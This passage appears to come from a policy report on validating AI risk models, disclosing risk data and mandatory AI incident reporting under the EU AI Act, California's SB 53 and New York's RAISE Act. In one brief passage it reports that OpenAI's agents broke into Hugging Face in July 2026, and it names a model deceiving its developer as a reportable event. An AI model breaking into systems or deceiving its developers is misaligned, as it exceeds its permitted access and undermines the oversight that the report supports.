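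The American Bankers Association had urged regulators to update SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The association's president said it had created uncertainty about AI and made it harder for banks to innovate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). His complaint is reasonable, since the guidance predates generative AI, but his members also save money when the rules are looser. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promises a request for information on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing that use, which Newsroom America describes as a resource rather than a new set of expectations.

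Bank validators can also compare a model's forecasts with frequent outcomes, which validators of AI risk models mostly cannot do. If a bank sets its daily value at risk at the 99% level, losses should exceed it on two or three of the year's 250 trading days. Ten such days would reveal a bad model within a year. Someone who validates a model of AI catastrophes has no such count and must rely mainly on examining the reasoning and testing individual inputs.

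### What outsiders need to see

An outside expert can't check numbers that the developer keeps secret, but publishing a detailed model of an attack could help attackers. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend tiered disclosure, in which developers share general findings widely and give detailed scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies. Some workshop participants thought that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

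Outsiders who see only a risk model's structure can notice a missing route to harm, but they can't find a wrong base rate. At least one body independent of the developer therefore needs to see the numbers too. Publishing many of them, such as how many hours agents work or what a safeguard costs, would hardly help an attacker, though a company may want to hide them from competitors.

Developers can also register forecasts before a release and have someone score them afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. This makes it hard to quietly change a forecast once the outcome is known.

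Companies may keep quiet about a danger they haven't fixed because disclosing it could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Safe harbour rules would protect those who report in good faith. Workshop participants pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral third party because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. The protection should probably cover the report but not the harm, or a company could escape liability for an accident by reporting it.

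Trout and colleagues suggest a similar anonymous system for AI at the US standards agency NIST, and a shared incident database for insurers. Insurers have a reason to keep good loss data from competitors, but Trout and colleagues argue that the data will quickly lose value as AI changes. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data. Its lessons helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get.

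The workshop also considered an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models from separate teams. Participants warned that a consensus-based body is vulnerable to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates.

### What the law makes reportable

The law requires developers to report some incidents to a public authority. Sidhu and colleagues compare the main legal definitions of these incidents. The table adds who receives the reports and when each rule applies.

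| Rule | What developers must report | To whom, and how fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | serious harm to people, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | the EU's AI Office and national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | duties since August 2025, EU enforcement powers since August 2026 |
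| California's SB 53 | "critical safety incidents" | the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | the same incidents as in California | a state office, within 72 hours | takes effect in January 2027 |

Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date for New York. An earlier version of that law tied reportable incidents to much larger harm, at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage, though it also covered some events that only raised the risk of such harm. If a rule required reports only after harm on that scale had happened, most years would have no reports.

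California's definition still leaves out many incidents. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. A model deceiving its own developer is the only kind of event that can count when nobody is hurt. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the year's best-known AI incident may not have been reportable under the state's law.

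Large developers in California must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, so officials can see some risk estimates before anything goes wrong. The EU's Code expects developers to use outside evaluators in many cases, but these evaluators test the AI system and could do that well without noticing a wrong base rate in the developer's risk model.

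### Which inputs the reports could correct

Mandatory reports would help most with estimating the reporting probability. A modeller could check how many of the reported incidents also appear in public databases, as researchers did with California's vehicle collisions, but only if the authorities released enough detail to match the cases.

The reports could also show how long incidents go unnoticed, since the European Commission's template includes the dates when an incident started, ended and was detected. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template doesn't define these dates. The end date could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Information on causes could show which safeguards failed and whether several incidents came from one flaw, but the Commission leaves most of this detail to follow-up reports.

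The reports would help estimate the rate of severe incidents, but only slowly. Even if developers report everything and a year passes without a severe incident, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about three a year.

Exposure, meaning the number of conversations or agent-hours in which incidents could occur, is harder to check because the reporting rules cover incidents but not exposure. Modellers would still have to estimate it unless developers were required to report it, as California requires for test-vehicle mileage.

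The reporting rules mostly don't cover near misses either, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording them in AI. Without such records, a modeller can't estimate how often a precursor leads to harm. Some researchers want near misses to be reportable, which would add work for companies and for the officials who read the reports.

The reports can't correct estimates of uplift. A report may show that criminals used an AI system in a successful attack, but not whether they would have succeeded without it. It also leaves out the attackers who used AI and failed. To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group without AI, as in a randomised trial.
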